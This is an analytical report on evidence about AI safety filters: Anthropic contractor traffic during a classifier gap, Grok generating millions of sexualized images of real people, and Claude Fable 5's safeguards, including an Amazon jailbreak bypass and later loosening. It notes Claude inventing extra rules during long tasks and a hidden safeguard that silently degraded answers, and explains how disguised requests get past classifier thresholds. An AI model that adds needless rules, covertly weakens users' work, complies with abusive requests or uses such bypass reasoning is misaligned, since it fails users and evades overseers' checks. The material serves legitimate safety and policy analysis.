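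The search probably didn't catch every case. If it caught half, the limit doubles to 120 per million. Sonnet 5 could have missed a request in disguised language, or a project spread over many conversations that each looked innocent. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic wants to keep 30 days of data on its most capable models because work on a biological weapon may not produce any single request that looks harmful. Anthropic should know roughly how many people asked about weapons in the red-teaming exercises, so it could estimate the catch rate by checking what share of their transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged.

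Misuse would also be hardest to recognize in the red-teaming transcripts, because a red-teamer can explain asking how to grow a pathogen as part of the job. Anthropic wrote that someone seeking a weapon could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts. By the same kind of reasoning, up to about 35 of the 378 could have been misuse without any appearing in a sample of that size. Reading more might not have helped much, since someone seeking a weapon can type the same questions as someone doing the job.

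The count of zero also depends on what qualifies as a case. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic closed accounts in the biology cases among its public users as a precaution, without finding bad intentions. By that standard, some of the handful of dual-use conversations might count. If five contractors had qualified, the upper limit would be about 210 per million, even if the search missed nothing.

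The 133 million exchanges aren't independent, because they came from only 50,000 people, who averaged about 2,660 each. Someone with no interest in weapons can send thousands of harmless messages, and reading them all doesn't show how many other people are dangerous. Dividing by exchanges instead of people would therefore make the result look far more reassuring than it is, since three divided by 133 million is about one misuse per 44 million exchanges.

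For example, suppose 20 people per million would seek help with a weapon, and each would send 1,000 harmful messages. A group of 50,000 contractors would have a 37% chance of including no such person. If it included none, an analyst who counted exchanges would report an upper limit of about 0.02 harmful exchanges per million, when the true rate in the wider population was about 7.5 per million, more than 300 times higher.

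The contractor traffic is still evidence when measured by the number of people. The hypothetical system described at the start had 10 million users, and its traffic could not show whether 1,000 of them (100 per million) or 50 (5 per million) would misuse it without a filter. If the contractors resembled these users and behaved as they would with no filter, the higher rate would produce an average of five cases among 50,000 people, and a search that caught every case would find none 0.7% of the time. At the lower rate, it would find none 78% of the time. Finding none would therefore favor the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of about 116, or about 11 if the search caught half the cases. The empty misuse record in the earlier example had a ratio of only 1.06.

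### Why the public might behave differently

That calculation assumes the contractors behaved like people who face no filter, but Anthropic didn't know the filter was off and so never announced it. Any contractor who avoided asking about weapons because they assumed there was a filter had no reason to start. The gap was a natural experiment that changed *s*, the share of attackers who succeed, but it left deterrence in place, so it probably hardly changed *a*, the share who try.

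In the hypothetical system, the filter deterred 950 of the 1,000 would-be misusers. If it deterred contractors to the same extent, only 5 per million would have tried during the gap, the same rate as if there were only 50 would-be misusers and none were deterred. The likelihood ratio then drops from 116 to 1, so the contractors' clean record doesn't favor either possibility. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on how much of the population the filter was deterring, which the company would need to learn before removing it publicly.

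Some contractors may have noticed that the models answered more than they expected, especially the red-teamers, whose work was to look for such answers. But the models were still trained to refuse harmful requests, so a contractor who tried once and got a refusal could easily have concluded that the safeguards were working. After a public announcement, people would know it was worth trying again.

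Unlike public users, the contractors were also doing a job, and they presumably expected someone to look at the conversations the company was paying for. Opening a public account is much easier for someone who wants a weapon than getting a job at a data-labeling vendor, so the public probably includes a higher share of such people, though nobody knows how much higher. The vendors' screening matters less because, by Anthropic's account, much of it was too weak to stop such people. The stolen API key also shows that the contractors weren't unusually obedient. Anthropic learned of that theft from an outsider, so it had limited ability to detect misconduct among these workers.

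Most of the conversations were also short, which Anthropic takes as a reason to think the gap did little harm. But members of the public can continue a project for as long as they like, so the short conversations are also a reason not to apply the result to them. Thezvi also doubts that only sustained use is dangerous, since a single good answer might solve the one problem someone is stuck on.

Even if the limit of 60 per million did apply to the public, there could be as many as 600 misusers among 10 million users. The true number could be zero, and most of the 600 would probably fail for other reasons, but that limit would not justify a company in calling the filter unnecessary. To lower the limit to 5 per million, the company would have to search all the traffic of about 600,000 people and find no cases.

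### Where the evidence is useful

The gap is evidence against misuse being common among people who happen to have access. If one contractor in a thousand had tried to get help with a weapon, there would have been about 50 cases. Even a search with only a one-in-ten chance of catching each case would have had less than a 1% chance of missing them all. So for a workforce doing assigned tasks under supervision, a short and unannounced failure of the filter probably carries little risk. This can help a company decide, for instance, whether to halt all contractor work while it repairs a classifier.

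It also supports complaints about false positives. In the shadow run on ordinary traffic, Anthropic's newest classifiers flagged 0.05% of requests. If contractors' requests were similar, the same classifiers would have blocked about 66,000 of their 133 million exchanges. The later search found no clear misuse among the contractors, so most of the blocked requests would presumably have been harmless or come from red-teamers doing their jobs. This is a good argument for a more accurate classifier but a weaker one for having none, because a filter against a very rare harm will mostly block harmless requests even when it is worth keeping.

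Anthropic could learn more by comparing contractor traffic from before and after April 2026, when the classifiers began running on these platforms. It can now count how often contractors try to get harmful answers with the filter on, and search the new transcripts with Sonnet 5 as it did the old ones. If the rate of attempts stayed the same, that would suggest that few contractors had known about the gap, but it wouldn't show what they would have done if they had known.

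The accident also casts doubt on other records of low misuse, because anyone relying on them assumes that the filter was running. Anthropic said the discovery made it think there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks this is the right worry, and that someone who claims to have got past the classifiers may well have found a route with no classifier rather than a jailbreak.

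## Grok's image editing with weak restrictions

Elon Musk's company xAI, which owns the social network X, launched easy image editing in Grok, the chatbot built into X, with weak limits on sexualized pictures of real people. Around New Year 2026, anyone reading replies on X could see that Grok would put a woman in a bikini if a stranger asked it to edit her photo. The weak limits were therefore visible to users, whereas nobody told Anthropic's contractors that a filter was off. X restricted the feature twice in the first half of January.

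### The launch and the restrictions

X users can tag Grok's account in a reply and get a public answer. According to Digital Camera World, an investigative report showed in May 2025 that Grok was fulfilling requests such as "remove her clothes" in these public answers, and Grok then began to refuse them. But The Quint searched X and found that Grok had fulfilled a request from December 17, more from December 27, and hundreds by December 30.

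X added a menu option for editing any photo on the network. SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* dates the launch to December 29. The feature was free at first, with daily limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On December 31 Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Interest surged that day, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

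French ministers reported Grok to prosecutors on January 2. By January 6, according to Fortune (2026), Britain's top technology official had demanded urgent action, and officials in India, Malaysia and Brazil had called for investigations. On January 8 or 9, depending on the report, X limited image-making through Grok's account to paying users. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10 and Malaysia on January 11, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12.

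On January 14, the day California's attorney general announced another investigation, X said it would stop anyone from using Grok's account to edit real people into revealing clothing. But according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X blocked users from generating new images of this kind only in places where such images were illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access to Grok by February 1, while authorities elsewhere continued investigating. Investigators searched X's Paris offices on February 3, and in June Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok had violated the country's privacy law.

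### Counting the images

Conger and colleagues got their totals from a company that collects posts on X. Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about fourteen times as many. The reporters ran two AI models on a large sample of the images, one to detect women and the other to classify whether an image was sexual. People checked a selection of the results.

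The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample from all the images Grok posted publicly over 11 days. It combined AI-assisted sorting with manual review, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). A third analysis, Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), comes from the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics and covers the days around the start of the surge.

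| Analysis | Period | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | January 1–7 | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29–January 8 | 20,000 | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing (including swimwear), or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
| Bouchaud | December 25–January 1 | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |

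The Times's figure of 41% implies that about 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images were sexualized images of women. That would be nearly a sixfold rise even if all 311,762 earlier images had been of that kind.

The Center's sample contained 12,995 sexualized images, of which 101 probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center scaled these up:

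estimated total = images posted × (number found in the sample / 20,000)

Applying the 65% rate to the roughly 4.6 million images posted gives about 3 million sexualized images, including an estimated 23,338 of children. If the sample was random, the 95% margin of error on the 65% is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is based on far fewer sampled images, so its range is proportionally wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000.

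Those margins cover only sampling error. Differences in what people count as sexualized affect the estimates far more. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, so about 43% of all the images showed women dressed that way, which is close to the Times's figure. The Center's share is higher partly because it also counted men and children. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, put the sexualized share at 85%, according to TechSpot.

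The 3 million images include some that their subjects wanted, so the total is not a count of victims. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, saw adult performers asking Grok to undress them in their own photos to benefit from the attention. But the estimates leave out everything people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

### What happened after each restriction

Oh's data allow a rough comparison of Grok's output before and after the paywall. Wired's *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs* (2026) reports that Grok was producing more than 7,700 sexualized images an hour two days before the paywall. Around the time the paywall took effect, or soon after, Grok was producing more than 1,500 harmful images an hour. If the two categories are the same, output fell by about 80%.

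The paywall probably caused much of the fall, but we can't tell how much from one number before it and one after. Indicator expected the fad to "peter out" anyway. Some users may also have moved to the private chatbot or the separate app. Wired found that people could still make far more graphic images there, and Oh's count of public posts would miss them. 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit* called the paywall "pretty leaky". So the restriction may have reduced both the amount of misuse and the share of it that outsiders could detect.

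There is less evidence on the January 14 ban, because the Times's and the Center's counts both stop on January 8. Conger and colleagues found that after the ban Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The ban didn't cover the app or the website. By March 19 xAI had limited image generation there to paying subscribers, but people were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok in June.

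### xAI's account and its critics

X put the responsibility on users. On January 3 it said that it removes illegal content and permanently suspends accounts. It added that anyone who prompts Grok to make such content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. In mid-January it said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity. Musk said he knew of no naked underage images made by Grok. His statement is consistent with the Center's estimate, because the estimate includes images of children in swimwear or underwear.

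xAI did not respond to the Times and sent Wired an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies". A widely reported apology was not the company's either. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out that the chatbot generated it because a user asked for one.

Critics blamed the product's design. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center, told the Times that earlier nudifying tools never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. Indicator cites a CNN report that the surge followed a meeting where Musk expressed frustration about restrictions on Grok's image and video tools. 404 Media saw the paywall as an attempt to make money from the abuse.

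The critics' argument is stronger. The threat of punishment was in place by January 3, yet Oh recorded her highest figure, 7,700 an hour, on January 7. Removal was also slow. SW Londoner reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in the Center's sample were still on X on January 15.

### How one short request drew in a crowd

Before Grok, someone who wanted a sexual image made of a real person usually had to look for a specialist site or app. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies one older route, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask others to make these images for them. A newcomer has to know the board exists and find someone willing to do the work. On X, someone already looking at a photo could get Grok to edit it by replying with a few words.

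Grok's replies were also public, so everyone who read a thread could see the request, the wording that worked and the result. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that 95.3% were replies, nearly all of them under someone else's post. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. Under a single post, Bouchaud found a series of sexualized and degrading requests from other users, and Grok complied with all of them. One picture, edited to show three Muslim women without their hijabs, drew more than 700,000 views, according to Wired.

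The trend also began with what looked like a joke. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women's Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) traces it to pictures of famous people, including Musk himself. Ordinary people soon became the main targets. Only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed a recognizable public figure.

The sample came from 8,500 accounts, too many to be a small group of dedicated abusers, though some asked only for harmless pictures. People who already made deepfakes noticed the newcomers. Indicator quotes one who complained that "too many people" were using Grok under girls' posts and would ruin it for the rest. This person wanted the activity kept to private groups.

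When people copy what they see, a small change in effort can have a large effect. Suppose 200 people see each image and one in 250 of them then requests another. Each image leads on average to *R* = 200/250 = 0.8 more, and

images per original request, counting all the copies = 1 / (1 − *R*)

which comes to 5. If an easier button raises the chance of copying to one in 210, *R* rises to about 0.95 and the total to 21. The viewers have become only about a fifth more likely to join in, but there are four times as many images. If *R* goes above 1, the number keeps growing until the audience runs out or the company steps in. In a private app hardly anyone else sees the image, so *R* stays close to zero. These numbers are invented, but they show why public replies could spread misuse that a private tool would not.

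Some of the people who joined in had probably never thought of editing a stranger's photo to undress them until they saw someone else do it. If so, the public examples increased both *N*, the number of would-be misusers in the earlier formula, and the share of them who tried.

### Old demand, imitation and users from other services

Some of the demand existed before Musk's post, as people were making these requests in May 2025 and again two weeks before he posted. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the platform's problem with such images extends far beyond Grok, and Indicator reports that dedicated nudifying tools reach millions of people.

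Users moving from other public sites can explain only a little of the surge. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports that over 24 hours on January 5 and 6, Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour from Grok and 79 an hour from the five other leading websites. If all 79 had moved to X, they would have made up about 1% of Grok's output. But that comparison leaves out private apps, and someone who switches to a free and faster tool may make far more images than before. A single day's count also can't show whether the other sites were losing users.

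The dates help a little in separating the effect of easier access from that of imitation. The Center's total of about 4.62 million images starts on December 29, and the Times's total of between 4.4 and 4.5 million starts on December 31. If both counted the same posts, Grok posted between 60,000 and 110,000 images a day on December 29 and 30. That leaves 13,000 to 27,000 a day for the week before. After Musk's post, the average was about 490,000 a day.

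Output seems to have at least doubled when the editing option arrived, then at least quadrupled after Musk advertised it. The second increase looks more like the result of publicity and copying than of easier access, since the option was already available. This separation of causes is rough, though, because people were already copying one another by December 30, and many only heard of the new option in January.

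### How far the case carries over

xAI did not take a tested filter off a stable product. A new option, weak limits and the owner's own publicity arrived within a few days of each other, so the fourteenfold rise can't be credited to any one of them. Grok had refused such requests for a while in 2025, but without knowing how often it refused, or how many people were asking, nobody can calculate what those refusals had been preventing.

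Causing the harm also took no skill. A user typed one sentence and saw at once whether it had worked, often in front of an audience. Getting help with a biological weapon is much slower and less certain, and anyone who wants it has good reason to hide it. Most serious cyberattacks also take some skill and secrecy. The fourteenfold rise therefore can't be used to predict what would happen if a company narrowed a biology or cyber filter.

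The case is a much closer guide to harassment, impersonation and other misuse that anyone can carry out and show off. Forecasts based on early use of such a feature can be badly wrong. On December 30, someone at xAI who averaged the previous nine days would have expected about 35,000 images a day. Over the next nine days, the average was 490,000 a day, including about 200,000 sexualized pictures of women. X took more than a week to impose its first limit.

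## Claude Fable 5, tightened after a bypass and then relaxed for biology

xAI gave Grok's image editing weak limits and tightened them once the harm was public. Anthropic did the reverse with Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026 with filters that it considered stricter than ideal and meant to loosen later. Three days later the US government forced the model offline over a bypass, and Anthropic brought it back with an even stricter cybersecurity filter. The company then loosened the biology filter in August and the cybersecurity filter in September, and reported fewer blocks in both areas in November.

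### A launch with wide margins

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the user sees a notice and gets an answer from a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback. Because honest users still get an answer, a false positive is less of a problem for them than a refusal would be, so Anthropic could accept more false positives.

Anthropic used that freedom most in biology. It sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8 because it worried that well-resourced groups would use the stronger model for dangerous research, and because models had become better at practical science. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, this broad filter was in addition to the narrower filter against chemical and biological weapons that the company already used on its other recent models.

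Anthropic drew finer lines in cybersecurity, sorting requests into four classes in a post after Fable 5's return. It wants the filters to block everything in the worst class, such as writing ransomware. They also block penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) and other work that professionals and criminals do in much the same way, because the company can't yet tell who is asking. Debugging and other plainly harmless work should get through. The remaining class is work that mostly helps defenders, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic isn't very concerned about this class but still blocks "a large fraction" of it as a safety margin.

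The margin also limits what a jailbreak can reach. Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100, and requests that score 80 or more are truly harmful. If the classifier blocks everything from 50 up, the margin runs from 50 to 80. An attacker who disguises a request takes some points off its score, so

most dangerous request that gets through = blocking threshold + points the disguise removes

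A disguise that lowers a request's score by 20 points lets the attacker reach requests that would otherwise score just under 70, which are still harmless. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and at the end of June it put every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in that category. If the company then raised the threshold to 70 to please its users, the same disguise would reach requests that would otherwise score almost 90, and the minor jailbreak would become a harmful one with no new work by the attacker. A static test with undisguised harmful requests would not detect the change, because they all score at least 80 and the classifier blocks them at either threshold.

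Anthropic first tried a different way to reduce false positives. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard against work on rival AI models, which could make answers less useful without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's reasoning that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and make very few mistakes. This reasoning has some merit, since a notice after every block gives an adaptive attacker the feedback they need. But honest users could not tell why their work was going badly, and after an outcry Anthropic made the safeguard visible within days. Suspicion persisted, and in late November an Anthropic executive denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage people's projects, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea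 el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic ante quejas* (2026).

### The Amazon bypass and the export controls

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US administration officials about a report by its researchers, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

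An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, citing a national security threat but giving no details. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter putting both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

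Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Officials regarded a Mythos-level model as a threat in a way other companies' models were not. A source familiar with their thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by dismissing the report instead of fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic replied that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. It tested weaker models on the same material, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's weakest class of models.

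Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that defenders need AI models to answer them to keep up with attackers.

On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better case about what the Amazon researchers obtained, and the government has published no technical argument against it. But the comparison with weaker models covers only the vulnerabilities in the report. If those were easy to find, every model would find them, and the comparison would be weak evidence about whether the same prompting could have drawn out something only Fable 5 can do. Anthropic says it could not, but describes no test of the technique on harder targets. The joint review took about two weeks, but the officials had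 to decide within a day, before they knew how large a hole there was in the filter on a very capable model.

### Blocking a known technique in over 99% of cases

Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the behavior described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the remaining cases may not contain enough detail to help an attacker.

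This is a static result, because Anthropic built a classifier to stop a technique it already knew and then measured how often the classifier stopped it. The figure shows that people who copy Amazon's method will nearly always fail, which is useful because many attackers do copy. It doesn't show what happens when someone rewords the method or tries another one, and an attacker who learns that the old method has stopped working has good reason to do both. Anthropic also didn't publish how many cases it tried or how varied they were.

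In Fable 5's launch tests, one of Anthropic's outside partners sent the model harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. Two days after the launch, Amazon called officials in Washington about a bypass. If the bypass reached only the safety margin, as Anthropic says, it doesn't contradict the test's result for the worst requests, but the score of zero had not ruled out a bypass serious enough to alarm the government.

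Anthropic had better evidence from adaptive attackers. Participants in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns to complete a simple hacking task and could backtrack and retry whenever the model blocked it. Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than the company's earlier public models did. All of these tests came before the July classifier. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, however, tested both the old and new safeguards, and according to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic says its researchers found them "extraordinarily strong". That description can't be compared with a figure like 99%. Franco's adaptive search, which got through on about 5% of harmful requests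 to Fable 5, gives a better idea of what a persistent attacker can do.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, even though the bypass it blocked had, by Anthropic's account, led to nothing dangerous. The tradeoff may still have been worthwhile, since the alternative was probably a longer suspension.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no shared way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that rates jailbreaks on four axes.

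| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools do as much | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two tries |
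| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. The company can raise the level if the sum seems too low for the danger, for example because no fix is in sight, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

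Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would be a CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Based on Anthropic's findings, the Amazon bypass would also be a CJS-0 by this standard.

The scale helps show what the two sides disagreed about in June, but its most important axis, capability gain, is also the hardest to score. The score depends on what the finder asked for, so a powerful technique tried only on an easy target will look harmless. It also depends on what other available models can do. Once several companies offer models that can find a certain kind of flaw, a jailbreak that unlocks that ability on any one of them adds nothing. This is true of each model considered alone, but each company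 could then loosen its filters because the others had loosened theirs. Discoverability can also change suddenly if a technique that a trusted researcher had kept secret leaks.

### What the wide margins cost

At launch, Anthropic reported that fallbacks happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes justified blocks as well as mistaken ones, so it is a ceiling on the disruption, not a false positive rate. It is also an average over all users, so it doesn't show how much some groups lost.

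For months, biologists paid for a model that passed most of their professional questions to a weaker one. In August, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that harmless requests from ordinary users also set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

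Security researchers lost help with penetration testing and exploit development, which are part of their daily work, and with much of the low-risk work that fell within the safety margin. They could use a weaker model or apply for access as verified professionals. The loss also affects other people, because a flaw that a defender fails to find stays open to an attacker who uses another tool.

The safeguards also hindered programmers who weren't doing security work. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* describes how Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, could treat a plain request to log in to a rented server as high-risk, even when Fable itself had set up the account. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, scored 60.9%. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026),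 the tasks behind that gap had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). Losing customers hurts Anthropic commercially, and it also affects safety if they move to models with weaker safeguards.

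A looser filter would still fix less than the complaints suggest. In November Anthropic explained that during long tasks Claude sometimes makes up extra rules for itself and keeps following them after they stop being useful. Infobae reports that the company saw this in both Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. A user who gets an overcautious answer can't easily tell whether a classifier or the model's own habits caused it, and changing the classifier would help only if the classifier was the cause.

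### The August change to the biology filter

On August 7, Anthropic announced that it had reduced biology-related fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85%. Over several weeks, it had added detailed exceptions for harmless uses to the classifier's constitution (its written list of rules) and then retrained the classifier. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

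An 85% drop could come from a more accurate classifier or a more permissive one. Suppose people send 1,000 harmless biology questions and 100 harmful ones.

| Hypothetical classifier | Harmless questions blocked | Harmful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 800 | 99 |
| More accurate | 120 | 99 |
| More permissive | 120 | 85 |

Both new classifiers block 85% fewer harmless questions, but the permissive one lets through 15 harmful requests instead of one. Real traffic contains far fewer harmful requests than this test does, so a count of fallbacks mostly measures how many harmless questions are blocked (middle column) and provides very little information about how many harmful requests get through (right column).

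Anthropic's change seems to have made the classifier both more accurate and more permissive. The company says the classifier became better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. It also moved the boundary to allow material it had deliberately blocked before. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. The announcement includes no miss rate, no comparison with the old classifier on the same harmful requests, and no results from attackers trying to get past the new one.

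Anthropic warns in the same post that sophisticated groups disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. New exceptions for medicine and teaching give these groups more disguises to try, and only people who deliberately pose as patients, doctors or students can show how well those disguises work. The system card for Fable 5.1 has a section on attacks against the cybersecurity safeguards, but no heading that covers attacks on the biology safeguards.

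The size of the change is also a little uncertain. In August, the 85% figure referred to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the August version is right and the filter still catches all the research it used to catch, research made up at most 15% of the old fallbacks, and the launch filter mostly stopped people with everyday questions.

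Even so, there is a reasonable case for the change. The newly allowed material is mostly what textbooks and doctors already provide, so someone who wants a weapon would gain little from it. Anthropic announced no change to the older, narrower weapons filter. It based its argument on which content is harmless, which doesn't depend on how many people would attack a weaker filter. It didn't rely on a low count of misuse, though it could have pointed to how seldom Fable 5 appears in its misuse reports. It is still unclear whether the new boundary also makes the dangerous content easier to reach, as in the example with the danger scores.

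Monitoring conversations afterward may catch some of what the filter lets through. Since June, Claude has assessed a large portion of its conversations for possible harm right after answering, and flagged some for further investigation. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Fable 5 this identifies 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% figures cover only conversations that the more expensive classifier flagged, so a harmful conversation that both systems missed would not lower them. Anthropic acknowledges that the system may miss people who deliberately try to evade it.

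### Looser filters on more capable models

In September Anthropic relaxed its cybersecurity safeguards too. With Fable 5.1, users of its programming agent could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. This time the company said that part of the drop came from a more permissive rule, which let everyone use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code. In June the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to get much of this help. Writing exploits, penetration testing and searching compiled programs for flaws remained off limits.

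Anthropic published more about attacks this time than it had for biology. It tested the cybersecurity safeguards with its own adaptive attacks, hired two outside organizations to do the same, and had the security company Gray Swan run automated tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which on the company's own scale does not rule out high-severity ones. Anthropic also kept a wide safety margin because the model had become better at hacking, and said the model's filters were still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5.

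The September release also loosened Anthropic's rule of keeping 30 days of traffic from its most capable models. Eligible businesses could use Fable 5.1 without any data retention until Anthropic finished a system that stores the data on the customer's own servers. Anthropic relaxed a filter and part of its monitoring at the same time for these customers, so a low count of misuse among them would be particularly hard to interpret.

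Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. If these reductions compound with the earlier ones, cybersecurity blocks fell to about 16% of their pre-September level (0.4 × 0.4) and biology blocks to about 9% of their launch level (0.15 × 0.6). These figures are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and the model itself changed in between. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the cybersecurity safeguards now resemble those on Opus 5.5, which means that within five months Anthropic had dropped much of the special caution it applied in June.

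Meanwhile the model behind the filters kept improving. In one exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged the model still short of its next threshold for biological risk. Thezvi agrees but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have crossed it.

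Even if Fable 5.2's safeguards let through the same share of attacks as Fable 5.1's, each successful attack would give the attacker a more capable model. To keep the risk constant as the model improves, the company would have to make its filters harder to beat or block a wider range of requests related to the most dangerous abilities.

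## ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions and the plan to relax them

Most of the people whom ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions protect are in distress, show it in what they write, and aren't trying to get past the restrictions. An attacker who wants help with a weapon, by contrast, may pose as a doctor or a student to get past Anthropic's filters. Ordinary traffic can therefore be much better evidence about the mental-health restrictions than about a weapons filter. OpenAI published evidence of this kind in October 2025, about two weeks after it announced that it would relax the restrictions.

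### The October 2025 announcement

On October 14, 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax the restrictions "in most cases". According to Maginative's *OpenAI to Ease ChatGPT Safety Restrictions, Add Adult Content for Verified Users*, users would be able to choose a more human-like personality for ChatGPT within weeks, and verified adults could have erotic conversations with it from December.

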